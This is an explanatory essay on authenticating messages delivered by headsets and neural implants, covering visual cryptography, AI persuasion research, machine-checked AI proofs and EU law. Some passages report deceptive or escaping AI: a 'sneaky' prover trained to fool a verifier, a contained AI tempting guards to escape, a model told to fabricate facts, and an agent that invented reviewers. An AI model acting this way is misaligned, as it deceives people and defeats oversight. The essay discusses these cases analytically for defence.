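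Six digits are enough for Bluetooth pairing because the protocol stops an impostor from generating new keys until the codes match. Without that protection, a match would take about a million attempts, which is easy for a computer. During pairing, one device first sends a hash that commits it to a random number without revealing the number. The other device then sends its own random number, and the first device reveals its number only after receiving it. The code depends on both numbers, so an impostor has to commit before finding out whether the codes will match. Each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, and the owner would notice repeated failures.

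However, matching codes protect only the connection. Malicious software inside the glasses would have the correct keys and code, and could still replace the text of a message after it arrived.

#### A secret agreed in person

People can also agree on a secret in advance. The FBI advises families to choose a secret word to ask for if a caller's voice might be a clone. This works well for a telephone call, but a compromised display could record the word the first time it appeared and then show it with any message.

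Using each secret word only once prevents the repetition, but the display could still wait for a genuine message, keep its secret word and change everything else. The word therefore has to depend on the message's content.

A railway could give a passenger a printed card with two random words for each day. Today, "amber" means board the train and "violet" means do not board. If the railway sends "amber", the headset displaying the message cannot change it into a believable warning not to board, because it has no access to the word "violet". If the railway picked the words at random from a list of 2,000, a guess would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. The passenger must take the headset off before reading the card, or its cameras will capture both words.

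A card like this can cover only a few messages chosen in advance. Visual cryptography extends the idea to any message that fits in a picture.

### Reading a message with a transparent sheet

In *Visual Cryptography* (1994), Moni Naor and Adi Shamir described a way to encrypt a picture so that a person can decrypt it by eye. The sender splits the picture between two transparencies. Each looks like random dots, but the picture appears when someone lays one on top of the other.

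The sender replaces every pixel of the picture with a small square divided into four parts. On each transparency, two of the four parts are black and two are clear. The sender picks one of the six possible arrangements at random for the first transparency. The second transparency gets the same arrangement if the pixel is white and the opposite one if it is black.

Suppose the random choice for both a white and a black pixel is a square with its top half black:

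| Pixel | First transparency | Second transparency | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Top black, bottom clear | Top black, bottom clear | Half black |
| Black | Top black, bottom clear | Top clear, bottom black | All black |

From a normal distance, the half-black square looks grey and the other looks black. The picture loses some contrast, but people can still read it.

A single transparency reveals nothing about the picture. Each of the six arrangements is equally likely on the second transparency whatever the colour of the pixel:

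P(arrangement | white) = P(arrangement | black) = 1/6

Someone who intercepts the second transparency therefore learns nothing from it, however much computing power they have. The method's security does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so neither a quantum computer nor an AI that is good at breaking cryptography would help them.

#### Why nobody should reuse a transparency

A person could receive messages by keeping the first transparency as a key and laying it over images that arrive on a screen. Naor and Shamir specify a different transparency for each page, because reusing one leaks information.

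An eavesdropper who sees two images made for the same key can tell whether their hidden pixels have the same colour at any given place, without ever seeing the key. The colours are the same if the two images have matching squares there, and different if one square has its top half black and the other has its bottom half black.

The same thing happens across the whole picture. Let k be an arrangement on the key, written as four bits with 1 for black, and let m be 0000 for a white pixel or 1111 for a black one. The image sent is k ⊕ m, where ⊕ is the same bit-flipping operation as in the stimulator example. Combining two images made with the same key gives:

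(k ⊕ m₁) ⊕ (k ⊕ m₂) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The key cancels out, leaving the outlines of both messages on top of each other. An eavesdropper who knows one of the messages can work out the entire key and use it to forge a new message.

#### How to detect a forged picture

Even a fresh transparency does not prove that a message is genuine. Someone who knows the picture's content can replace chosen squares with their opposites, turning white pixels black and black pixels white. The same weakness lets a stranger change an encrypted command to a brain stimulator without reading it.

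*Visual Authentication and Identification* (1997), by Moni Naor and Benny Pinkas, describes ways to detect whether an untrusted device has altered a message. Its example is a customer paying with a smartcard, which has no screen and must communicate through the shop's terminal. A rigged terminal could show one price and charge another, much as a compromised headset could alter a message on its way to the wearer.

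In their simplest method, the picture has two areas. One shows the message, and the other should be completely black once the transparency is in place. The customer knows which area is which, but the terminal doesn't have that information. If the terminal alters the black area, light specks appear and the customer rejects the message. A forger has at most a 1 in 2 chance of picking the message area.

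More areas make forgery harder. With k areas, the sender secretly picks which ones will show the message, and there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to choose at least one. A forger has to change all of those areas and no others, so the chance of success is at most:

1 / (2ᵏ − 1)

With ten areas, that is 1 in 1,023, but the customer has to compare several small copies of the message.

Another method hides the position of the message. The sender prints a thin frame at a random place on the transparency, and the real message must appear inside it. If the picture is 300 by 400 pixels and the frame is 100 by 200, the frame has about 200 × 200, or 40,000, possible positions. A forger who wants to produce one particular false message has to guess the position. If the customer noticed every wrong pixel, the forger would succeed at most once in 40,000 attempts.

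People are less observant than that. If t is the number of wrong pixels that a customer might overlook, and u is the number of badly formed squares they might overlook, the forger's chance is at most:

4 × (t + u) / number of positions

If t and u add up to 100, this gives 400 / 40,000, or 1%. The security depends heavily on human eyesight and attention, and Naor and Pinkas left measuring these abilities as an open problem. They also showed how to use one transparency for several messages by dividing it into a grid, but each part of the grid can be used for only one message.

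These methods also assume that nobody else sees the transparency and that the image stays the same after the person places the transparency over it. Both assumptions fail for someone wearing a mixed-reality headset, because its cameras would record the transparency and the headset could then draw any message in its place. The same would apply to a visual implant that gets its picture from a camera. Visual cryptography therefore protects against an untrustworthy screen only if the person can trust any device through which they view it.

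### What a headset can do for its wearer

A headset's operating system can restrict what apps draw. In 2017 Kiron Lebeck and colleagues published Arya, a prototype that does this with rules. One rule might make a virtual object transparent if it covers a pedestrian. As Wang and colleagues point out, Arya limits where and how virtual objects appear, regardless of what they mean. A false warning about a train could appear in an empty part of the view without breaking any rule.

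Arya's approach might have prevented one of the tricks Wang and colleagues tested, in which virtual flowers hid a real rubbish bin. It would have been less useful against the copies of toy blocks, which did not need to hide anything. The researchers therefore proposed further defences but did not test them.

They mainly propose that the operating system record the origin of everything in the wearer's view, so it can mark what came from an app and what came from the cameras. Permanent marks would spoil a film or game, so they suggest clear marks for work and fainter ones for entertainment. Of their 26 participants, 18 supported adjusting the marks to the situation. A wearer could also ask at any time for a view without anything apps had added. The Orange Book included a similar feature, which let users ask at any time to see the secrecy label on their session.

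An origin mark would show the railway passenger that an app, not the station, had produced the warning, but not which AI wrote the words. The warning might still affect the passenger despite the mark, since most of the people who walked round virtual obstacles in the experiment knew the obstacles were virtual.

The operating system could also ask the user to confirm an important action, such as a purchase, just as a phone asks before an app uses the microphone. The check would then not depend on an app that may be compromised. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because it interrupts people only when a mistake would matter. But the prompt needs its own trusted path, or an app could display a fake prompt. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier attack on virtual-reality headsets in which a malicious program copied the whole interface and sat between the wearer and the real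 system.

An AI system could automatically compare the finished picture with the headset's scan of the room and look for additions that might mislead the wearer. One existing method takes about 9.6 seconds, far too slow to check each frame before the wearer sees it. A warning several seconds later might prevent a bad purchase but not a stumble. App stores could look for malicious apps before release, but this is difficult because honest and malicious apps use the same drawing functions.

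Training could teach wearers that someone might attack a headset, which several participants had never considered. Wang and colleagues compare this to the early days of email fraud, when people had to learn that such fraud existed. They recommend teaching wearers to touch an object before relying on it, and suggest that headsets add a slight shimmer to virtual objects near a hazard. They also cite evidence that knowing about manipulative design alone does little to protect people from it, so training would have to support the other defences.

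### When the operating system is compromised

Most of these defences depend on an uncompromised operating system. An attacker who controls it can remove the origin marks, relax the drawing rules and approve purchases without asking the user. The attacker could even imitate the app-free view, because the same software draws the views with and without apps.

Some headsets have hardware that makes such a takeover harder. In *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm*, Cayir, Acar and colleagues (2024) examined 30 devices and report that Microsoft's HoloLens 2 has a security chip that stores cryptographic keys, while Pico's headsets check their system software when they start. A start-up check can stop an altered system from loading, but not an attacker who exploits a flaw after start-up. Even if the security chip keeps its keys secret, a compromised system could still draw "verified"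 beside a forged message, because the chip has no display of its own.

A stronger design would give the trusted part of the headset its own way to signal the wearer. Some laptops have a light wired to the camera's power supply, so software cannot turn on the camera without turning on the light. A headset could have a similar light inside the frame, or a small separate circuit that adds a mark to the picture after the operating system has drawn it. The circuit itself would also have to check the message, because the mark would be worthless if the main system could request it for any message.

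The table compares the defences on the same questions. The last column covers someone who relies on a visual implant for all their sight and cannot remove it.

| Defence | With a compromised operating system | With a visual implant that stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on what apps may draw | Fail | Could work if the implant enforces them |
| Origin marks | Fail, unless a separate circuit adds them | Could work, but use some of a very coarse picture |
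| Prompts before important actions | Fail, unless they appear on another device | Could work through sound or touch |
| Touching an object | Works for solid objects | Works for solid objects |
| Separate device | Works with the headset off | Works if it speaks or vibrates |
| Comparing short codes | Does not protect the displayed text | Does not protect the displayed text |
| One-time words | Work if the headset never sees the list | Work if the user learns and receives them by ear |
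| Visual cryptography | Works with the headset off | Fails, because the user sees the transparency through the implant |

In the middle column, only the defences that avoid the compromised display still work. This is awkward for manufacturers, because a headset's main attraction is that the wearer does not have to take out a phone. Few people would take one out to verify a routine message, so it makes more sense to reserve the separate check for messages involving money, medical settings or urgent instructions.

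Implant users need an off switch that software cannot override. If an external transmitter powers the implant, the user can take the transmitter off. An implant with its own battery could be switched off with a magnet, as some older deep brain stimulators were. But ordinary magnets and shop security gates sometimes switched those stimulators off by accident. Losing artificial sight without warning could be dangerous, for instance while crossing a road.

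Turning off an implant, like taking off a pair of glasses, does not identify the sender. The user still needs another way to learn that, and hearing is the obvious choice. Someone who relied on implants for both sight and hearing could use touch, for example through a small separate device that vibrates in patterns they have learned. It would be too slow for long messages, but it would need only one pattern for "genuine" and another for "false". The device would have to receive and check the message itself, and the user would have to know which message the pattern referred to.

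### What is an approval worth?

A neural interface might one day show its user a question and read the answer from their brain. A bank could receive a signed "yes" without the user moving or speaking. The approval is meaningful only if the user saw the bank's actual question, meant to say yes, and gave that answer to that question. If one system handles both the display and the recording, the bank's only evidence for all three comes from that system.

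This system could show "Remind me tomorrow?" and pass on the user's "yes" as consent to a loan. It could also make up the answer without asking the user. The signature would be valid in both cases, because the interface holds the signing key.

Naor and Pinkas suggest a way to confirm an instruction that a person sends through an untrusted machine. The receiver sends back the instruction it received, in a form that the machine cannot alter without the person noticing, and the person confirms it with a password. If the machine had changed £20 to £2,000, the person would see £2,000 in the reply and withhold the password. The password should work only once, because the machine receives it too and could otherwise reuse it to confirm a later instruction.

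A bank could adapt this for an implant user by telephoning them. A recorded voice would say, "To pay £20 to Alice, use the code 4821," and the user would give the code through the implant. The bank would accept the code only for that payment, so the implant could not use it for a different one. This would work only if the implant cannot change what the user hears or answer the telephone itself.

### A lock that opens with an imagined phrase

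Researchers have already built a simple control that works through imagined speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with severe speech or movement difficulties who had electrodes in the motor cortex. Most speech implants require users to try to speak, which can be tiring. The researchers also decoded sentences that three of the participants only imagined saying.

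With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong, depending on the participant. With 125,000 words, it got 26% to 54% wrong. Error rates this high would be a serious problem for approvals, although a choice between only "yes" and "no" should be easier to decode.

Decoding imagined speech also raises a privacy problem, because a user might not want the device to output everything they say to themselves. When two participants counted coloured shapes, the decoder picked up rising numbers even though nobody had told them to count in words. When tested on free thought, the decoder could not produce accurate, intelligible sentences, and most of its output was gibberish.

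In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues made a lock to prevent unwanted output, which opened only when the user imagined a keyword. The keyword appears to have been "chitty chitty bang bang", based on a file name in the data published with the paper. The participant imagined sentences with or without the keyword at the start, and the system had to decide in real time whether it was there.

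It was right 98.75% of the time (95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%), figures that match 79 correct decisions out of 80. This is an impressive result for an unusual phrase, but it comes from one participant, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, who was following instructions. The researchers call their privacy measures "initial explorations".

The overall accuracy counts both failures to open and accidental openings, so it does not show how often the lock would open by accident during an ordinary day. Even if only 1 unrelated sentence in 100 opened the lock, someone who silently formed 1,000 such sentences a day would open it about ten times.

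The lock also does not prove consent, because it only detects a phrase in brain activity and cannot show that the user understood a question or answered freely. Whoever controlled the decoding software could switch the lock off or invent the output, and the user might have no way to tell.

The study also found that imagining a word, hearing it and reading it silently produced similar patterns of activity in the motor cortex. In one participant, the researchers could identify which of seven words she was hearing with 92% accuracy, compared with 80% when she tried to say them aloud. This makes approvals more difficult, because a system that controlled what its user saw or heard might be able to present the keyword, or the word "yes", and record the reaction as if the user had chosen to say it. Nobody appears to have tested this. The patterns for reading and listening were generally weaker than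 those for attempted speech, so a well-designed decoder might be able to distinguish them from it.

An attempt to speak would probably be better evidence of intention than an imagined word. Kunz and colleagues found a separate signal, which they call "motor intent", that distinguished trying to say a word from only imagining it, even in a man who could move only his eyes. They also trained decoders to recognise attempted speech but ignore imagined speech. This worked on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it in live use. Such a decoder would reduce the risk of a device treating a passing thought as an answer, but it would not help if somebody had tampered with the device.

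For an important decision, the user could confirm the answer without the implant. The woman who tested the lock communicated mainly with a writing board or a tablet, and the man who could move only his eyes communicated with eye movements. A helper could read the bank's question aloud from a separate device and record the reply. The user would have to trust the helper, but the implant would no longer control both the question and the answer.

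## Does knowing the sender make the message worth believing?

Knowing who sent a message helps a recipient decide whether to believe it only if they also know how honest the sender is and how often it is right. A message is genuine if it comes from its apparent sender and nobody has changed it. It is honest if the sender is not trying to mislead, and correct if its contents are true. Signatures and attestation only help to show that a message is genuine. For some messages, mainly in mathematics, the recipient can check the content directly and does not need to know the sender.

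### Genuine messages that are wrong

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert about an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "this is not a drill", but there was no missile. The state's emergency agency had sent the alert through its normal system, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. The employee responsible said he had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. Anyone who checked the sender would have found that the false alert did come from the agency, and the employee who sent it apparently believed it.

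AI companies also make honest mistakes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on open problems in mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on.

A genuine message can also be dishonest. In one part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information when arguing with people.

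A forged or dishonest message can also be correct. If a prankster sends a warning about a train's brakes in system X's name and the brakes are in fact faulty, the passenger should still stay off the train. The same is true if X invents a brake fault and the train happens to have one.

### How persuasive is AI?

The largest study on the subject, by Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues by text with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

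The typical set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than when people read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of chatting remained.

Facts and evidence worked better than psychological techniques. Telling a model to concentrate on information produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point. Extra training helped more. The researchers raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9 by choosing whichever reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the small model about as persuasive as a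 much larger one.

The more persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. So even a recipient who had verified the exact model would need to see its instructions to know how far to trust it.

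The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Llama made slightly more inaccurate claims when told to fabricate, but was no more persuasive. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and get more of them wrong when they make as many as they can.

A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world debating champions, and many of them could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

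| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

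Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). But the effects on opinions mostly faded, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

These participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and most had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy. The results do not show how many people would obey an unexpected warning from an AI.

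Both studies also used text on ordinary screens. No known study shows that a message delivered through glasses, a headset, an earpiece or an implant persuades people more than the same words on a screen. If AI's advantage comes from making many claims quickly, a visual implant that shows a few letters at a time would remove most of it. A voice in someone's ear could still carry a long argument.

### Do people discount a message from an AI?

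The most direct test suggests that people don't give less weight to a message when a label says an AI wrote it, so such labels may not protect them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read policy messages that were labeled as AI-written, labeled as human-written, or unlabeled. The messages moved their opinions by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

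Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI, especially compared with a human expert. In another, people considered a source less competent when they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. These findings are compatible, because someone can call an argument weak and still change their mind after reading it.

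The labels generally distinguished an AI from a human, so they do not show how people would react to a verified message from a famous system they believed was cleverer than any expert. A label naming such a system might make the message more persuasive.

### A message that anyone can check

The October manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science that Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns colouring the points of a network in which each link has a rule that the colour at one end allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links to colour the rest, and trying another colour for the first point if the rules clash.

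According to the unique games conjecture, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules, say 99%, from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the problem can be extremely hard even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

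OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from fixed rules. The result does not depend on who sent the proof.

This let mathematicians accept the theorem before they understood the proof. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly any human had understood any of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years, but she found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

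The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean version. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's Lean version covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

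People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone typed "n is less than 1" instead of "n is 3 or more". The only natural number below 1 is 0, and any number to the power 0 is 1 in Lean, so the statement would mean only that 1 + 1 is not 1. Lean would accept a proof of that, but we would learn nothing about Fermat's theorem from it.

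According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that the code did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960. Its Lean code covers only a lesser result in the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture.

For the Unique Games Conjecture, people have to check that the code defines a game and NP-hardness in the usual way, which should be much less work than following the proof. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet compared the collection's formal statements with the original problems. In November, Xena reported that people had still not done so systematically, but saw no reason to expect failures.

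Sometimes a theorem's statement alone is very long. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a type of algebraic structure. Defining the theorem's terms takes about 5,600 lines of code.

Yang–Mills theory underlies the modern understanding of nuclear forces. Physicists found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered about it was slightly too weak to show that OpenAI had constructed the right theory, according to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed.

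The written proof can also differ from the one Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. They also show that no computer program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing, though an expert can still check a particular statement. If a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, readers can rely on the Lean proof that it is true, but they still have to examine the written argument to learn why.

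The recipient also has to run the check, or trust someone who did. The Xena post describes Anthropic's request for a review of its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code was 13 million lines long and needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. The reviewer first put it in an isolated environment, because code from an AI could in theory delete files. Lean itself had a bug this year that could have let a false proof through.

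### Training models to give checkable answers

Most messages cannot be translated into Lean, so researchers have also tried to train models to explain themselves in ways people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while a "sneaky" one learned to write wrong solutions that it would also accept.

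As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A clear explanation from a model trained to be helpful is therefore useful, but a dishonest model can also learn to write convincing explanations.

Later in 2024, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day extended this approach to setups with several provers and tested some of these setups on computer code. In mathematics, Lean has since become the more important checker, because a clever explanation cannot make it accept a false step. But Lean doesn't make proofs easier to read, as Moshkovitz's struggle with the Unique Games paper shows.

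### Can inspection make a stranger's message safe?

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) is about a message from an extraterrestrial civilisation. Such a message resembles one from an unknown and much more capable AI, because the recipient cannot establish the sender's intentions or the limits of its abilities.

A short text or simple picture can do harm only through its meaning. For example, a threat to destroy the sun might cause panic even if it were false. People could print a short message and study it on paper. Reading a longer one might require a computer, and the recipient could then end up running the sender's code. Even decompressing a file or typesetting a page of equations can mean following instructions the sender wrote.

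The obvious precaution is an isolated computer. Hippke and Learned imagine one on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it, running an AI that arrived in the message. People would learn nothing from the AI unless they talked to it. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or tempt a guard whose daughter was dying. If it has some chance q of escaping each year, the chance that it is still contained after n years is:

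(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, this probability falls to 37% after a century and keeps falling toward zero. The paper concludes that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty.

The conclusion is correct that containment can't be certain, but escape is not inevitable. If the guards learned from experience and halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance of escape would never exceed 2%. They could also switch the computer off after a year. The persuasion experiments partly support the worry about guards, but changing someone's opinion on a policy is much easier than getting them to break a strict rule. The maintainers on GitHub refused the Mythos 5 agent's code despite the reviewers it had invented.

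Hippke and Learned think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, so they strongly encourage people to read such a message.

#### Limiting the length

A strict limit on a message's length reduces what its sender can do. If the recipient decides in advance how to respond to every possible message, a message of n bits can lead to at most 2ⁿ different actions. A one-bit answer can therefore only choose between two actions, such as boarding a train and waiting. If both are acceptable, even a hostile sender can do little damage.

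Length limits also seem to reduce persuasion. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write about 50 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before each reply. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters but still moved opinions by almost 10 points. They imposed both restrictions together, so the result does not show the effect of a word limit alone. A 50-word limit also leaves less room for evidence, and too little for a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

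#### Waiting and sharing

Waiting gives the recipient time to look for errors and may make the message less persuasive, since the effects of persuasion fade over months. Neither persuasion study measured how much they fade overnight, which would matter more to someone deciding whether to act tomorrow.

Sharing a message lets people with different knowledge examine it. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017) describes an open experiment in which scientists and the public worked together to decode a pretend alien message. The message contained 1,902,341 bits, which equals 7 × 359 × 757, a clue that the bits formed seven rectangular pictures.

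But people who read the same text can't independently confirm it. In the 2026 persuasion study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, so friends who all consulted the same system might all be misled. Someone with separate evidence, such as a train driver who has inspected the brakes, is more useful than another reader. Sharing a harmful message also makes it impossible to contain.

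The physicists who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills work first withheld the material while they checked it, which caused controversy. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released everything they still held and marked it as unassessed. They still favoured a short delay before release, but thought the physics community should set the policy.

### The cost of ignoring a true warning

People can take months to check a proof, but they don't have that long to check a warning about a train that is about to leave. Looking for confirmation can also be dangerous. Before a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, many residents did not take shelter at the first siren. They waited for a second sign that the danger was real, partly because they had heard sirens so often.

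In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. Forged warnings from an AI could similarly make real ones less effective.

Whether to obey a warning depends on more than whether it is probably true. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss from ignoring a real danger, and C the cost of obeying. On average, obeying is worthwhile if:

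p × L > C

Suppose boarding a dangerous train would be 10,000 times as bad as waiting for the next one. The passenger should wait if the chance of danger is above 1 in 10,000. A warning in a famous AI's name might have a 1% chance of being genuine even after passing a very good check. If genuine warnings were right half the time, the chance of danger would be about 1 in 200, so the passenger should wait even though the warning is almost certainly forged.

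If passengers followed this rule, a single sentence could empty a train, and forgers who knew this would probably send many more false warnings. If forgeries increased a hundredfold, the chance of danger would fall to about 1 in 20,000, and the passenger should board. Each forgery therefore makes it more reasonable to ignore the next warning, even if it is true.

A sender can also exaggerate the loss, L. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises Pascal an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the trade look worthwhile. A warning that millions will die unless the reader acts has the same structure. The sender can make the number as large as they like, so the recipient needs an estimate of the loss that doesn't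 come from the sender.

A warning is easier to judge if it includes something the recipient can check quickly. A guard who is told only "Do not board the train" has nothing to inspect, but one who is told "the rear door of the third carriage is unlocked" can check the door in a minute. Even if the door is unlocked, the same message could include a false claim about the brakes.

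## Which laws apply to messages that reach the senses or the brain directly?

Several laws apply, but legislators wrote most of them for chatbots, medical devices or stored data, so they only partly fit messages sent directly to someone's eye or brain. The European Union bans some manipulation by AI and requires AI systems to identify themselves as AI. The EU and the United States require makers of medical implants to secure them. A few US states protect information that a device collects from the nervous system, but hardly any rules cover which signals a device may send to it.

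### When is manipulation illegal?

The broadest rule is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in certain harmful ways. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) lists four conditions that must all be met. Someone must have sold, supplied or used the system. The system must have used one of these techniques. The technique must have had the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

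Article 5's ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a system learned to manipulate people from its training data. But the ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the maker took suitable precautions, and it usually doesn't cover a chatbot that makes things up. A false train warning that an AI produced by mistake would therefore probably not violate the ban.

The Act's *Recital 29* lists machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier because they allow "a higher degree of control of what stimuli are presented". Recitals explain a law's purpose and impose no duties of their own. Recital 29 also protects lawful medical treatment, so a doctor may adjust a brain stimulator to improve a consenting patient's mood.

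In the guidelines' main example of a brain-computer interface, a person plays a game using headgear that detects brain activity, and an AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal private information, such as bank details. The harm comes from what the headgear reads. The guidelines include no example of a device that puts a message into someone's sight or hearing through the nervous system.

A sentence displayed clearly in a lens isn't subliminal, because the wearer sees it. The hidden picture changes that nudged people towards answering "cat" are a better fit, but they probably wouldn't meet the third condition, because the European Commission excludes minor influences. The Commission also expects the harm to each person to be significant, so a tiny influence on millions of people might not be banned even if it changed the result of a vote.

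A case would be hard to prove. An authority can act before any harm happens, and it can use a test from consumer law that asks how the technique would affect an average person. But it still has to show a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. That requires knowing what the wearer saw, and a headset or implant may not keep a copy. The wearer may also be a poor witness, like the girl who attributed her laughter to a picture of a horse.

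Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. No authority is publicly known to have applied the ban to a headset or neural interface.

The United States has no general equivalent. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and some states restrict particular products. For instance, New York enacted limits on certain chatbot behaviours towards children in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

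### Who has to say that a message comes from an AI?

Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI systems that interact directly with people to disclose that they are AI. It also requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, such as watermarks or signed records. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. That deadline has passed, so all of Article 50 is now in force. The extension came from an amending law that the EU published in July, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law also postponed the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used for safety in many medical devices.

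Both duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional using the system, has a separate duty, which is to label deepfakes and some published text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what each duty covers.

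The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI covers anything they can perceive and understand, including physical signals, but the marking duty covers only text, images, audio and video. An AI that communicated through vibrations would therefore have to identify itself but would not have to mark the vibrations. An image is defined as "capable of being seen by humans", which might or might not include letters produced by stimulating the visual cortex. A change of mood caused by an electrode fits neither duty well.

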